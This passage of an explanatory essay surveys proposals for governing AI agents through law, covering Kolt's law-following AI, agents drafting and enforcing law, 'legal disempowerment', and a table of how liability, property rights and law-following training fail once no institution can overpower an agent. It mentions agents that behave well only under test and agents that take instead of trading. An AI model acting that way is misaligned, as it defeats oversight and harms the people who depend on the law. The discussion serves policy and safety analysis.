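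Kolt would prefer agents that accept rules as standards for their own conduct, which Hart called the internal point of view. Such agents might respect a law's purpose where its wording leaves a gap. But he doubts that researchers know how to produce them, or how to distinguish them from agents that only behave well during a test. He also notes that Claude's constitution does not list obeying the law among its absolute constraints. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every AI model's constitution could in principle be required to begin with a common section that takes precedence over the rest, and Kolt suggests that law could be that section.

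Even an agent that respects the law's purpose may influence how the law develops. Kolt describes three roles that agents are starting to play. They are subjects of law when they act in ways the law permits or forbids, such as copying data from a website for a start-up. They are users of law when they negotiate a licence or, perhaps later, sue a supplier. They are makers and enforcers of law when they draft rules, interpret them or look for offenders. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has announced plans to do so nationally, and some American judges have used AI for research and drafting.

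A corporation that wants a looser rule has to persuade the people who write it, but an AI agent may be writing the rule itself. Kolt worries that developers would then be using the law to control agents that were changing it. The same few models may also do most of the legal work. If one model drafts a statute and a copy of that model advises the judge, the judge is less likely to notice the statute's faults. Agents could also change rules faster than people can learn them, or set standards of care that only another AI could meet. People would keep their formal rights but lose the ability to take part in their own legal system, which Kolt calls legal disempowerment.

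### If the agent outgrows its check

The proposals depend on different things, and they fail at different points as an agent becomes stronger:

| Proposal | What it relies on | If no human institution can overpower the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood with liability | Assets that a court can seize | Fails, because the court can no longer seize them |
| Property and contract rights (Salib and Goldstein) | Trade that pays better than attack | Fails once taking is cheaper than paying |
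| One legal system for people and robots (Hanson) | Robots that need the law to restrain one another | Could hold while they stay balanced and do not exclude people |
| Law-following AI (O'Keefe and colleagues) | The agent's own disposition to obey | Could hold if the training worked and people still control the law |

Liability and trade are most useful for agents that a court can still overpower. A government could use both by letting an agent earn money and fining it for small offences. Salib and Goldstein think their external incentives go further than O'Keefe and colleagues' internal motivation, but those incentives disappear when the agent becomes most dangerous.

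An agent built to obey the law can keep doing so after institutions lose the ability to check it, because its obedience never depended on the threat of punishment. But people would then be relying on the agent's character, as Bhutanese citizens once relied on their king's, and could do nothing if it changed. Governments would therefore have to test and license agents before that happens.
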